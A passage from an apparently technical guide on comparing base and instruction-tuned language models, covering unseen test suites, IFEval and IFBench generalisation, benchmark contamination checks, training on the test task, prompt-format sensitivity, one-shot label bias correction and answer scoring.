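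| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU 0\*, PopQA 15, TruthfulQA 6 | MMLU-Pro 0\*, GPQA 0\* |
| Reasoning | BBH 3\*, DROP 3 | AGIEval English 0\* |
| Maths | GSM8K 8\*, MATH 4\* | DeepMind Mathematics 0\* |
| Coding | HumanEval 0, HumanEval+ 0 | BigCodeBench 0 |
| Instruction following | IFEval 0, AlpacaEval 2 0 | IFEval-OOD 0, HREF 0 |
| Safety | Average of six tests, 0 | None |

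The whole unseen suite is zero-shot because Lambert and colleagues wanted prompts like those people write, although the DeepMind Mathematics prompt includes three sample answers for each kind of problem to show the notation. The left and right columns therefore often differ in prompt style as well as in questions. The unseen suite has no safety test, so the split can't show whether the safety gains extend beyond the six tests that guided development.

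On average, the recipe's gains carried over to unseen tasks. Between instruction tuning and the final model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 rose from 64.9 to 68.8 on five development benchmarks and from 29.9 to 32.4 on their unseen counterparts. Lambert and colleagues say that the later stages also helped on the harder unseen coding test. That is true of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 11.5 to 7.4. The test has 148 problems, so the drop amounts to six problems and may be noise.

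The unseen suite was more useful for judging individual datasets. Lambert and colleagues retrained the smaller model, leaving out one part of the instruction data each time, and compared results on paired benchmarks. One pair was IFEval and IFEval-OOD, which works the same way but has 52 different constraints.

| Left out of instruction tuning | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
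|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Maths data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The persona data is synthetic, and about 30,000 of its examples train the model on the 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. Including it raised the IFEval score by 19.2 points but did not improve performance on new constraints. Including the maths data raised the score by 8.0 points on MATH and by 9.0 on a maths benchmark not used in development. On the development scores alone, both datasets would have looked successful, and the persona data more so.

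### When a habit breaks the scoring

Maths generalised less well in the next stage of training. As Lambert and colleagues added preference data, scores on MATH improved more consistently than scores on DeepMind Mathematics. From instruction tuning to the final model, the 8-billion-parameter version gained 12.2 points on MATH and 3.1 on DeepMind Mathematics.

Formatting seems to be part of the explanation. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas, while DeepMind Mathematics requires plain notation, such as `x**2` for x squared. The trained models kept writing LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, in both their reasoning and their answers.

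To score an answer, the evaluation program finds the sentence containing it and strips the full stop and any dollar signs around the formula. It then compares the result with the reference answer, character by character. If they differ, it uses a mathematics library to check whether they are equivalent. If the reference is `3/4` and the model writes `\frac{3}{4}`, the value is correct but the strings don't match, and a library expecting plain notation may fail to read the LaTeX. Lambert and colleagues found that the model's habit of writing LaTeX often interfered with its intermediate reasoning and also made the extraction fail. Formatting is their main hypothesis for the gap, but they don't estimate how much of it each effect explains.

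So a low score on an unseen task can mean that the model's skill generalised but its answer format didn't. This is a failure of sorts, because the model ignored the notation specified in the instructions, but it isn't evidence of weaker mathematics. Answer extraction also mattered within MATH, where accepting three ways of marking the final answer instead of one sometimes raised the reported score by up to 10 points. An evaluator who sees a surprising drop on an unseen benchmark should first count the answers that the program couldn't parse, separately for the model before and after training, and read some of them.

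### The same skill with new constraints

IFEval's popularity made it an obvious target for training. Developers can use the programs that check its constraints to produce training data or rewards. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters now score above 80%.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test how much of models' success on IFEval reflects a general skill. IFBench keeps IFEval's method but uses 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Its 300 prompts add these constraints to requests from real users that WildChat had never released, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. The final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

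That gap of 53.5 points doesn't measure overfitting alone, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints. Even a model with no special preparation for IFEval would probably do worse on IFBench. Their training experiments come closer to separating difficulty from unfamiliarity. They wrote another 29 constraints for training, different from those in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's. They then trained the DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 further, rewarding it for every constraint it met, with up to five or six in one prompt. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. (Their introduction gives 45.9 for IFBench, but their tables assign that figure to a different model.) Since none of the IFBench constraints was in the training data, at least part of the original gap came from training on too narrow a range of constraints.

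Smaller variations show where the learning stopped:

- Training on more of IFEval's own constraints mattered for the IFEval score but much less for IFBench.
- Changing only the numbers in a constraint was enough to cost something. A model that trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one that trained on the same range as the test. A range that included the test values and went beyond them worked as well as the matching range, and often better.
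- Leaving out all length constraints, or all keyword constraints, hurt IFEval most. Leaving out those on upper and lower case barely mattered.

As the model improved on IFBench, it got worse at the underlying tasks, which IFBench doesn't measure. One request combined a word problem about a flower shop's profits with instructions to use certain words and highlight certain sections. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1, judging how well the answers dealt with the underlying request, preferred those from before the training. The score on AlpacaEval, which compares general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for overall quality, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30. Most of the gain on new constraints disappeared once the model also had to give a decent answer. IFBench results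 should therefore appear next to a measure of whether the model did the task.

#### Where newer models stand

When IFBench came out in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50. Open models have since passed 50. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scores 68.1 on IFBench and 93.8 on IFEval. Olmo comes from the institute that built IFBench, and its training targeted precise instruction following. In the same table, Gemma 3 27B and the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 Instruct have almost the same IFEval score (85.4 and 85.3) but score 31.3 and 57.7 on IFBench. IFEval scores are no longer a good guide to how such models handle constraints they haven't seen before.

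In a related test of 2026 frontier models, *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) generated 784 document-writing tasks with requirements on both content and form. When each constraint applied to one section of the document, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 and Kimi K3 averaged 0.95. When the constraints applied to the whole response, as they do in IFEval and IFBench, Kimi K3 led with 0.84, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.65. These scores can't be compared directly with IFBench scores. The small GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71 on the whole-response tasks, which suggests that something besides general ability determines the result. The model that judged the content also agreed only moderately with people (an F1 score of 0.73). Still, frontier models don't yet follow arbitrary constraints reliably. Goldstein and colleagues also found that training on Pyatkin and colleagues'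 new constraints barely helped on these tasks, so even "more varied" practice may have been fairly narrow.

IFBench is becoming less reliable as an unseen test because its constraints are public and a companion training set exists. Evaluators can't assume that the constraints are new to a model trained since mid-2025.

### Looking for leaked questions

These distinctions don't help if the test questions are in the training data. The standard check for this contamination looks for *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive tokens, that appear in both. A run of about eight tokens seldom matches by chance, except in stock phrases.

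Lambert and colleagues used runs of eight, and counted a test question as overlapping with a training prompt when

(tokens of the question inside a shared 8-gram) / (all tokens of the question) > 0.5

They treated a whole training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. They entirely removed datasets that overlapped with the unseen suite. For the development suite, they sometimes removed only the matching examples, which made up 11.3% of one popular maths collection.

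Olmo 3's training data is far larger, so Ettinger and colleagues check it in two passes. A detection pass samples n-grams from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index built from the benchmarks. Where it finds a match, a second pass extends the comparison in both directions and counts how many neighbouring n-grams also match. If the count exceeds a threshold, they remove the document.

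The first version of the tool missed SQuAD and DROP, two reading tests, partly because DROP's questions are short and most of each item is the passage. The revised version compares the question, passage and answer separately and gives most weight to the question. For multiple-choice tests, it matches the full text of the answers, because a lone "B" appears in many unrelated texts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes another open model, reuses the tool with matches of eight tokens instead of the default five.

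#### A leak does not always raise the score

Ettinger and colleagues then ran midtraining twice, once on the original data and once on the cleaned data. Much of the contamination came from existing collections, including Flan, and in some cases the data included entire validation or test splits.

Scores on DROP, SQuAD and a set of competition maths problems dropped substantially when the leaked material was removed. The cleaning removed answers the model could have memorised, but it also removed legitimate training examples, including more than 60,000 from DROP's *training* split. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two losses.

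On GSM8K, by contrast, the model trained on the cleaned data did better, even though all of the benchmark had leaked. Ettinger and colleagues cite an explanation from the makers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked copies were in a different format from the evaluation's, so what the model learned from them did not help. Scores on other benchmarks didn't change because the benchmarks were too easy or too hard. For example, the model scored near zero on a set of LeetCode programming problems with or without the leak.

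A positive contamination check is therefore a reason to doubt the score, but only a second training run can reliably show how much contamination affected it. Evaluators who can't do one can at least report scores on clean and contaminated items separately, though the two groups may differ in difficulty.

#### What the search misses

A reworded question may share no long run of tokens with the original. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for these "semantic duplicates", which they define as training items that teach a model enough to solve the test item. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, first by similarity of meaning and then with a model judge. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises,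 and for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. Olmo 3's filter would have removed 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. Filters from other developers did about as badly.

They also measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a test of reasoning over short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by the same amount on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. At four duplicates per 10,000 items, the rate they estimated for real data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related detective benchmark didn't improve, though Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it and the test could easily have missed a small gain.

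How worrying this is depends on what counts as a duplicate. Their definition includes a training problem that is more general than the test problem, and we should expect a large body of code to contain such problems for beginners' Python exercises. A student who has practised flattening nested lists hasn't cheated when that exercise appears on the exam. They also found no natural duplicates in Olmo's data for MuSR, the benchmark with the clearest effect. The most important result here is that training on part of a benchmark raises scores on the rest, so the clean half can't serve as a control for the contaminated half, and new items from a known dataset are unseen only in a weak sense.

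Newer filters try to catch rewording directly. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) shortlists similar pairs and uses a model to classify each as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or method, or merely similar in style. It flagged around 3% of the shortlisted pairs as severe.

#### Which leak matters for a comparison

The effect of leaked test questions on a comparison before and after alignment depends on which training data contained them. If they were in the pretraining data, both models were trained on them, so some of the effect cancels. Not all of it necessarily does, because the base model may have memorised an answer that it gives reliably only after learning to respond to questions. If the questions were only in the alignment data, any boost to the aligned model's score counts in full as a gain from alignment.

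Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for the final reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 Instruct contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark that the Olmo team reports. The team has since corrected the error. An evaluator with limited time should search the alignment data first, because it is much smaller than the pretraining data and more developers publish it. If neither dataset is public, as with most commercial models, nobody outside the company can rule out a leak.

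### Practice on the task, with nothing leaked

Even if none of the test items appeared in the training data, one model may have had far more practice than another at the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call such practice "training on the test task" and argue that this difference alone can decide which model scores higher. They object to reading the resulting scores as differences in underlying ability, but they don't regard the practice as cheating, since developers have good reasons to prepare a model for what it will have to do.

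They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line because developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining at about that time. Then they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C the compute used for pretraining, c the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r the accuracy of guessing, and ε noise. N is 1 for a model trained after the cutoff date and 0 for an older one. θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

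They corrected for this by fine-tuning every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and some 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot, many of them from chance level, while the newer ones gained little. Afterwards θ was about half a point on both benchmarks and not significantly different from zero.

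After the correction, scores still rose with pretraining compute and followed it more closely than before, which is evidence that heavy fine-tuning doesn't simply make all models look alike. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created gaps deliberately, using only older models. Copies fine-tuned on the practice data differed from the originals by 9 and 22 points, and giving both groups further practice closed these gaps.

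Another experiment makes it unlikely that leaked questions explain the newer models' higher scores. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by the probability a model gives to the text of each option, and newer models had no advantage when scored this way. When the researchers labelled the same options with letters and had the models pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Memorised questions should have helped in both versions, so the advantage came from having learned how to answer lettered questions.

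Alignment training gives a model a lot of that kind of practice, so the argument applies directly to base and aligned models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested it there. They were unhappy with fine-tuning as the correction, because the choice of practice data moved one model's score on a set of 500 MATH problems by more than 16 points. Their substitute needs almost no data:

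1. Reinforcement learning on one labelled problem teaches the model the format.
2. The model then answers the benchmark's questions many times over. Its own most frequent answer to each question stands in for the correct one, and it receives a reward when it agrees with that answer.

The second step uses the test questions but not their answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and tested on the rest, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

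They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model for mathematics, and to a range of models that others had fine-tuned from it. In published results, the fine-tuned versions with 7 billion parameters scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After all the models were given the same practice, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model scored higher than several of the fine-tuned versions. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's worked solutions and kept its lead.

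The 27-point figure probably overstates the change, since the scores come from several papers with different set-ups. The corrected base model is also no longer a base model, because it has been through a short course of reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares a little of this training with a lot of it. It shows that a little training can reproduce much of the reported gain, at least in mathematics, where a majority vote among a model's own answers is often right. The method has no obvious equivalent for summaries or advice, because there is no majority answer to count.

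Whether to correct for an aligned model's familiarity with the test tasks depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model to deploy should compare the aligned and base models as they are, because users won't fine-tune the base model first and will benefit from the aligned model's familiarity with the task. But a raw zero-shot gain doesn't establish that alignment made a model better at reasoning, since the gain may come from that familiarity. The most direct test is to fine-tune both models equally on the task before comparing them. If fine-tuning isn't feasible, the one-shot comparison is a weaker substitute.

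## Writing the zero-shot and one-shot prompts

After choosing the test items, an evaluator still has to decide how to word the instruction, which chat template to use, which single example to include in the one-shot prompt and where to put it, and whether the model may reason before it answers. A choice that helps the aligned model may hurt its base model.

### Wording and layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of differences that a human reader would ignore. They varied the capitalisation of field names such as "Passage", the punctuation after them and the spacing between fields. For each of 53 classification tasks they sampled ten such formats, kept the examples the same, and computed

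spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

The median spread was 7.5 points, and on one task LLaMA-2-13B varied by 76 points. Ten formats give only a lower bound on the full range. The choice of format also sometimes changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format about 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using a single format throughout doesn't solve the problem.

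Instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves sensitivity to the prompt largely intact, according to the literature review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, MMLU accuracy varied by 18.3 points for the aligned Llama-3.1-8B and by 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, and choosing the right character could rank any of the models first.

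GPT-4o varied even more, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with "@". The model is less fragile than that range suggests. Its average over the 30 characters was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, and the question mark alone, which few people would use to separate examples, accounts for more than half of the variance. A line break worked well overall. Zero-shot prompts avoid the issue because they have no examples to separate.

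Some of the sensitivity to the prompt comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven aligned models twelve versions of each prompt. When they picked Gemma-2-9B's ARC-Challenge answers by comparing option probabilities, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the model wrote its answer and a model judge compared it with the key. On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

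This is good evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates the problem for aligned models. It doesn't cover base models, whose rambling output may be harder for a judge to score. The average score can also stay stable while the answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions, and the verdict was the same under all twelve prompts for only 52% of the questions.

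An evaluator should write several instructions before seeing any results, run both models on all of them, and report the mean and range of the scores. At least some of the instructions should be worded differently from those in the alignment data. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* notes that aligned models do worse on valid phrasings that weren't in their training data, so testing only familiar phrasings would overstate the aligned model's performance.

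### Chat template or plain text

*LLM DNA* (2025) argues for omitting the template when comparing aligned models with base models. Its method uses models' outputs to infer which models are related, and was 1 to 3% more accurate without templates. This supports omitting templates when tracing a model's ancestry, but has little bearing on which input gives a fair benchmark score.

Two other papers used plain text and also tried the template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how closely models' preferences between paired items match a reference ordering. Aligned Qwen2.5 models beat their base models at every size with either input, though the template changed some of the margins considerably. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tried to reproduce published maths scores for aligned models. With the template,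 three Qwen models fell short of those scores at every difficulty level, so the paper ran the models without it. But answers in that experiment were limited to 50 tokens, and a model in chat mode may use them all before giving a number.

The template matters most for free-form answers, where even a base model responds to a chat-like layout. The practical course is to run the aligned model with and without the template, because the score with it reflects what users get and the score on plain text can be compared with the base model's score on identical input.

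### What one example supplies, and where it goes

A single example can show the model the form of the answer, the words to use as labels, and sometimes the task itself. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) reports that a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 extracting the departure date from flight requests was right 4.0% of the time zero-shot and 97.9% one-shot. A single example can't have taught the model what a date is, so it must have shown the model what to copy and where to stop.

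In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) used eight worked solutions to GSM8K problems to test whether examples help models through their format or their content. Common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in the output as the answer, but the prompt told models to put the answer in a LaTeX box. Zero-shot scores were low as a result, and adding the examples raised them. The researchers then replaced parts of the examples with "xxx", starting with the questions, then the solutions, and finally the phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step until it returned to the zero-shot level. After they corrected the program to read the box, strong aligned models did best with zero-shot prompts, so the examples had mainly taught these models to make the answer the last number in their output. Some weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained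 from examples after the correction, presumably because the worked steps helped them.

For open-ended requests, examples in the prompt can provide much of the alignment. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) added components separately to the prompts of Llama 2 base models. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Prompt for the base model (Huang and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion |
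|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.91 | 2.12 |
| With headings that mark query and answer | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| With headings and general instructions | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| With three example exchanges only | 4.28 | 4.73 |

The small model with examples beat the large model without them. A single example might achieve less than three, which they didn't test.

A base model can only take the example as text before the question. For an aligned model, the evaluator can put the example in the user's message or present it as an earlier exchange, with the solution in the assistant's turn. Su and colleagues put examples in the user's message because users do the same. An earlier exchange gives a stronger cue about the form of the answer because it presents the solution as the model's own previous reply. *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for evaluating Chinese language models, compared a single string of text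 with a structured dialogue history. The effect of the format differed between chatbots, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT were insensitive to it. Newer models may behave differently, so the safest choice is to put the example in the user's message, which keeps the wording closest to the base model's prompt, and to check the other placement on a sample of items.

### Label bias and its correction

The example can also distort the answers. Zhao and colleagues found three biases in GPT-3:

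- *Majority-label bias* favours labels that are frequent in the prompt. In a one-shot classification prompt, one label has all the examples and the others have none. On a topic task with 14 labels, one example lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 they tested from 36.0% to 25.9%, and they attribute such drops to the model repeating the example's label.
- *Recency bias* favours labels near the end of the prompt. Reversing the order of two film reviews cut accuracy on sentiment from 88.5% to 51.3%. A one-shot prompt has no order to reverse, but its only example is also the most recent one.
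- *Common-token bias* favours words that were frequent in pretraining, and needs no example at all. On the same topic task, zero-shot GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set had equal numbers of each.

Copying affects generation too. In a fact-completion task with four examples, half of the model's answers repeated an example's answer, when only a quarter should have.

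Zhao and colleagues correct for these biases by replacing the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Any preference the model then shows must come from the prompt or from pretraining. They divide it out:

corrected score of label y = p(y | prompt with the test input) / p(y | prompt with "N/A")

The probabilities are first rescaled so that the permitted labels sum to 1. The label with the highest corrected score is the answer.

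In their example, a sentiment prompt with one negative and one positive review gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, and hence 38.2% of being Negative. Suppose a real review then gets 58% Positive and 42% Negative. Uncorrected, the answer is Positive. The correction gives

Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

and the answer becomes Negative. With two labels, this simply raises the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. The review scored above 50% but below what the model gives to no review at all.

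Because the bias depends on the whole prompt, the evaluator must measure it again for each model, wording and example. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs. An aligned model might respond to "N/A" by asking for the missing text, and its label probabilities would then be weak evidence of bias, so the evaluator should also read what the model writes. The results should include the uncorrected score too, because people who use the model won't apply the correction.

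### Drawing several examples

If an example can bias answers towards its own label, a one-shot score depends on which example the evaluator drew. Zhao and colleagues drew examples at random five times for each task. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over those draws.

| Task and size of GPT-3 (Zhao and colleagues) | Zero-shot | One-shot | One-shot, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
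| Sentiment of film reviews, 2.7 billion | 57.2 | 67.3 ± 7.9 | 79.1 ± 8.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, 175 billion | 71.6 | 93.3 ± 2.8 | 94.7 ± 1.4 |
| Topic, 14 labels, 2.7 billion | 36.0 | 25.9 ± 4.4 | 61.6 ± 2.9 |
| Entailment (RTE), 175 billion | 57.8 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 62.8 ± 2.3 |
| Director named in a film query, 13 billion | 36.3 | 58.6 ± 21.4 | 72.8 ± 4.0 |
| Departure date, 13 billion | 4.0 | 97.9 ± 0.6 | 95.5 ± 4.6 |

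The correction usually raises the mean, but it doesn't reliably reduce the spread. On sentiment with the smallest model, two evaluators using the same weights and test set who each drew one example would typically get scores about 11 points apart (√2 × 7.9). Averaging over five draws reduces the standard error to 7.9 / √5, or about 3.5 points.

A one-shot result needs at least five draws of the example, and ten if the spread is large. The examples should come from a training split, never from the test items. In classification, the example should come from each label equally often, so that no label benefits overall. Both models should get the same draws, so that the evaluator can compute the gap between them for each draw and report its mean, standard deviation and extremes. Readers need the extremes because alignment could raise the score by 6 points with one example and lower it by 4 with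 another.

### Whether the model may reason first

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raises many scores and makes the rest of the prompt matter less. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) tested six aligned models on seven benchmarks. Asking the models to reason before answering raised average zero-shot accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%. Adding automated searches for better instructions and examples raised the average only to 66.3%. Qwen3 4B rose from 41.7% to 66.2% on MMLU-Pro, while the average for o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers, fell by half a point.

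Many aligned models explain their answers even when instructed not to reason, so a test with a tight length limit ends up measuring brevity. Under the 50-token limit in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Qwen3-32B, whose answers were often cut off, got 5.6% of the hardest maths problems right, while the far smaller Qwen2.5-3B got 8.2%. An evaluator can compare models without reasoning by reading their answers from the option probabilities, but a comparison with reasoning needs a length limit that both models rarely reach.

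For models trained to reason at length, even a good example may lower performance. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave five such models relevant worked solutions, and they did worse on competition maths and GPQA than they had zero-shot. In *MSCoRe* (2025), a benchmark of multi-stage reasoning tasks, one example lowered a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's score on the hard tasks from 40.3 to 31.8, but helped two weaker models.

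*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one example gave the best accuracy at three model sizes, and the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 467% higher than with a direct prompt. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the direct prompt must have scored below 18%. Such a low score for a reasoning model suggests that the prompt suppressed the reasoning or that the scorer missed answers. The evidence that examples hurt performance is more convincing, though none of it comes from current frontier models.

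### Sixteen models, and twenty tries at each question

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) has several of these problems. It compares eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH (Math-500), and MedCalc, a set of about a thousand clinical calculations. Its main result is that base models score higher zero-shot, often by a wide margin, and that aligned models need examples to catch up.

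The table shows the aligned model's score minus the base model's, in points. The last two columns score Math-500 with two different grading programs.

| Model (Munjal and colleagues) | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, 8 examples | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, one-shot | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | −12.3 | +5.0 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
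| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | −22.6 | −1.1 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | −33.1 | −11.9 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | +4.8 | −4.6 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −9.9 | −2.9 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | −6.8 | −19.1 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +2.8 | −4.2 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 | −14.6 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

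On GSM8K, aligned Llama3-70B scored 58.2% zero-shot and 91.5% with eight examples, while its base model scored 90.8% and 95.4%. Munjal and colleagues suggest that aligned models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on their own reasoning.

The researchers tested the two kinds of model differently, though. Their measure, pass@20, counts a question as solved if any of 20 tries is right, so a model with an independent 10% chance on each try would pass 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). For the base models, they started each try with a different first token, which produces 20 different attempts. For the aligned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls randomness by raising each token's probability to the power 1/temperature before rescaling. At 0.05, a token with 60% probability becomes about 3,300 times (1.5²⁰) as likely as one with 40%, so the aligned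 models gave nearly the same answer 20 times.

Answer extraction also differed between base and aligned models. A small helper model extracted the answers from the base models' free text. Aligned models had to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired malformed output where possible.

Several of the aligned models' scores are implausible as measures of ability. On zero-shot GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8% and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 67.6%, although Kimi-K2 solved 94.2% of the much harder Math-500 problems. Aali and colleagues measured 89.0% on zero-shot GSM8K for aligned Llama 3.3 70B, a later release in the same family, with a single try per question. Models that get the output format wrong until they see examples would produce this pattern, and Cheng and colleagues found such a failure on GSM8K. Munjal and colleagues don't report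 enough to confirm that it also happened in their tests.

The MedCalc results don't support the explanation that aligned models merely need an example. Adding one example raised the aligned model's score relative to the base model's in four of the eight pairs and lowered it in the other four. Repeated tries also distort scores on this benchmark, because many answers are small whole numbers on a clinical scale, and 20 varied guesses will often include the right one. The base Qwen3-0.6B passed 93% of the diagnosis questions, against 68% for the aligned Kimi-K2.

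The MedCalc tables seem to contain errors, too. The one-shot results for base Qwen3-0.6B match the zero-shot results for base Qwen3-8B in every category. Adding a request to think step by step doesn't change any of the eight base models' scores in any category. These results deserve little weight until someone reruns the experiments.

The Math-500 result is more useful because it shows that a formatting habit can account for an apparent alignment tax of more than 10 points. With the standard grader, alignment seemed to lower Qwen3-8B's score by 12.4 points and Qwen3-14B's by 10.8. With Math-Verify, another grader, the losses were 0.0 and 0.8. For Kimi-K2, the sign of the difference changed between graders, although a gap of 0.4 points is only two problems. Neither grader is reliable. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had typeset the fraction in display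 style, and both graders rejected a bare "C" where the answer key had "(C)" in text formatting.

Munjal and colleagues compare a base model using a strong decoding method with an aligned model using a weak one. They say they make no causal claim about instruction tuning, and they leave identical sampling for both kinds of model to future work. To isolate the effect of tuning, an evaluator would have to use the same sampling and answer extraction for both, and report single-try accuracy alongside pass@20.

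### The same prompt for both models, or the best one for each

Like the chat template, the wording of a shared prompt can favour one model even when decoding is identical. An instruction usually favours the aligned model, while an unfinished sentence usually favours the base model. Giving each model its own best prompt removes that advantage, but the result then depends on how much effort went into each prompt.

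The Llama 2 experiment illustrates the second problem. With general instructions and three example exchanges, the 70-billion-parameter base model got higher grades than the chat version in every variant that Huang and colleagues tried, although the chat versions scored higher at 7 and 13 billion parameters. But the chat models had no examples in their prompts, so the 70-billion result compares a carefully written prompt with a plain one as much as it compares two models.

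Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, gave 95 base and aligned models the same instructions, question and options. The prompt for base models ended with "the correct answer is:", while the prompt for aligned models ended with a question and was placed inside the chat template if the model had one. This compromise keeps the content the same and adapts only the form. It takes little extra work, but it still depends on one person's guess about which form suits which model.

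The usual compromise is to report two comparisons. The first gives both models the same plain-text prompt. The second uses each model's best prompt, chosen from the same number of candidates per model using the same development items. The evaluator then scores the chosen prompts on a separate test set. Aali and colleagues also kept test items out of their prompt searches. If the test items were used to choose among a dozen prompts, the best prompt's score would partly reflect luck.

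Suppose a base model scores 41% and its aligned version 63% with a shared prompt, and they score 58% and 66% with each model's best prompt. Alignment then adds 22 points for someone who uses the shared prompt, but 8 points for someone who searches for a better one. If the models rank differently in the two comparisons, the evaluator should report both rankings and the full text of every prompt.

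## Scoring classification tasks

An evaluator can turn a model's output into a choice among the permitted options in two ways. *Option scoring* compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and takes the most probable one, without having the model write a reply. Alternatively, the model writes a reply, and a program, a person or another model extracts the choice from it.

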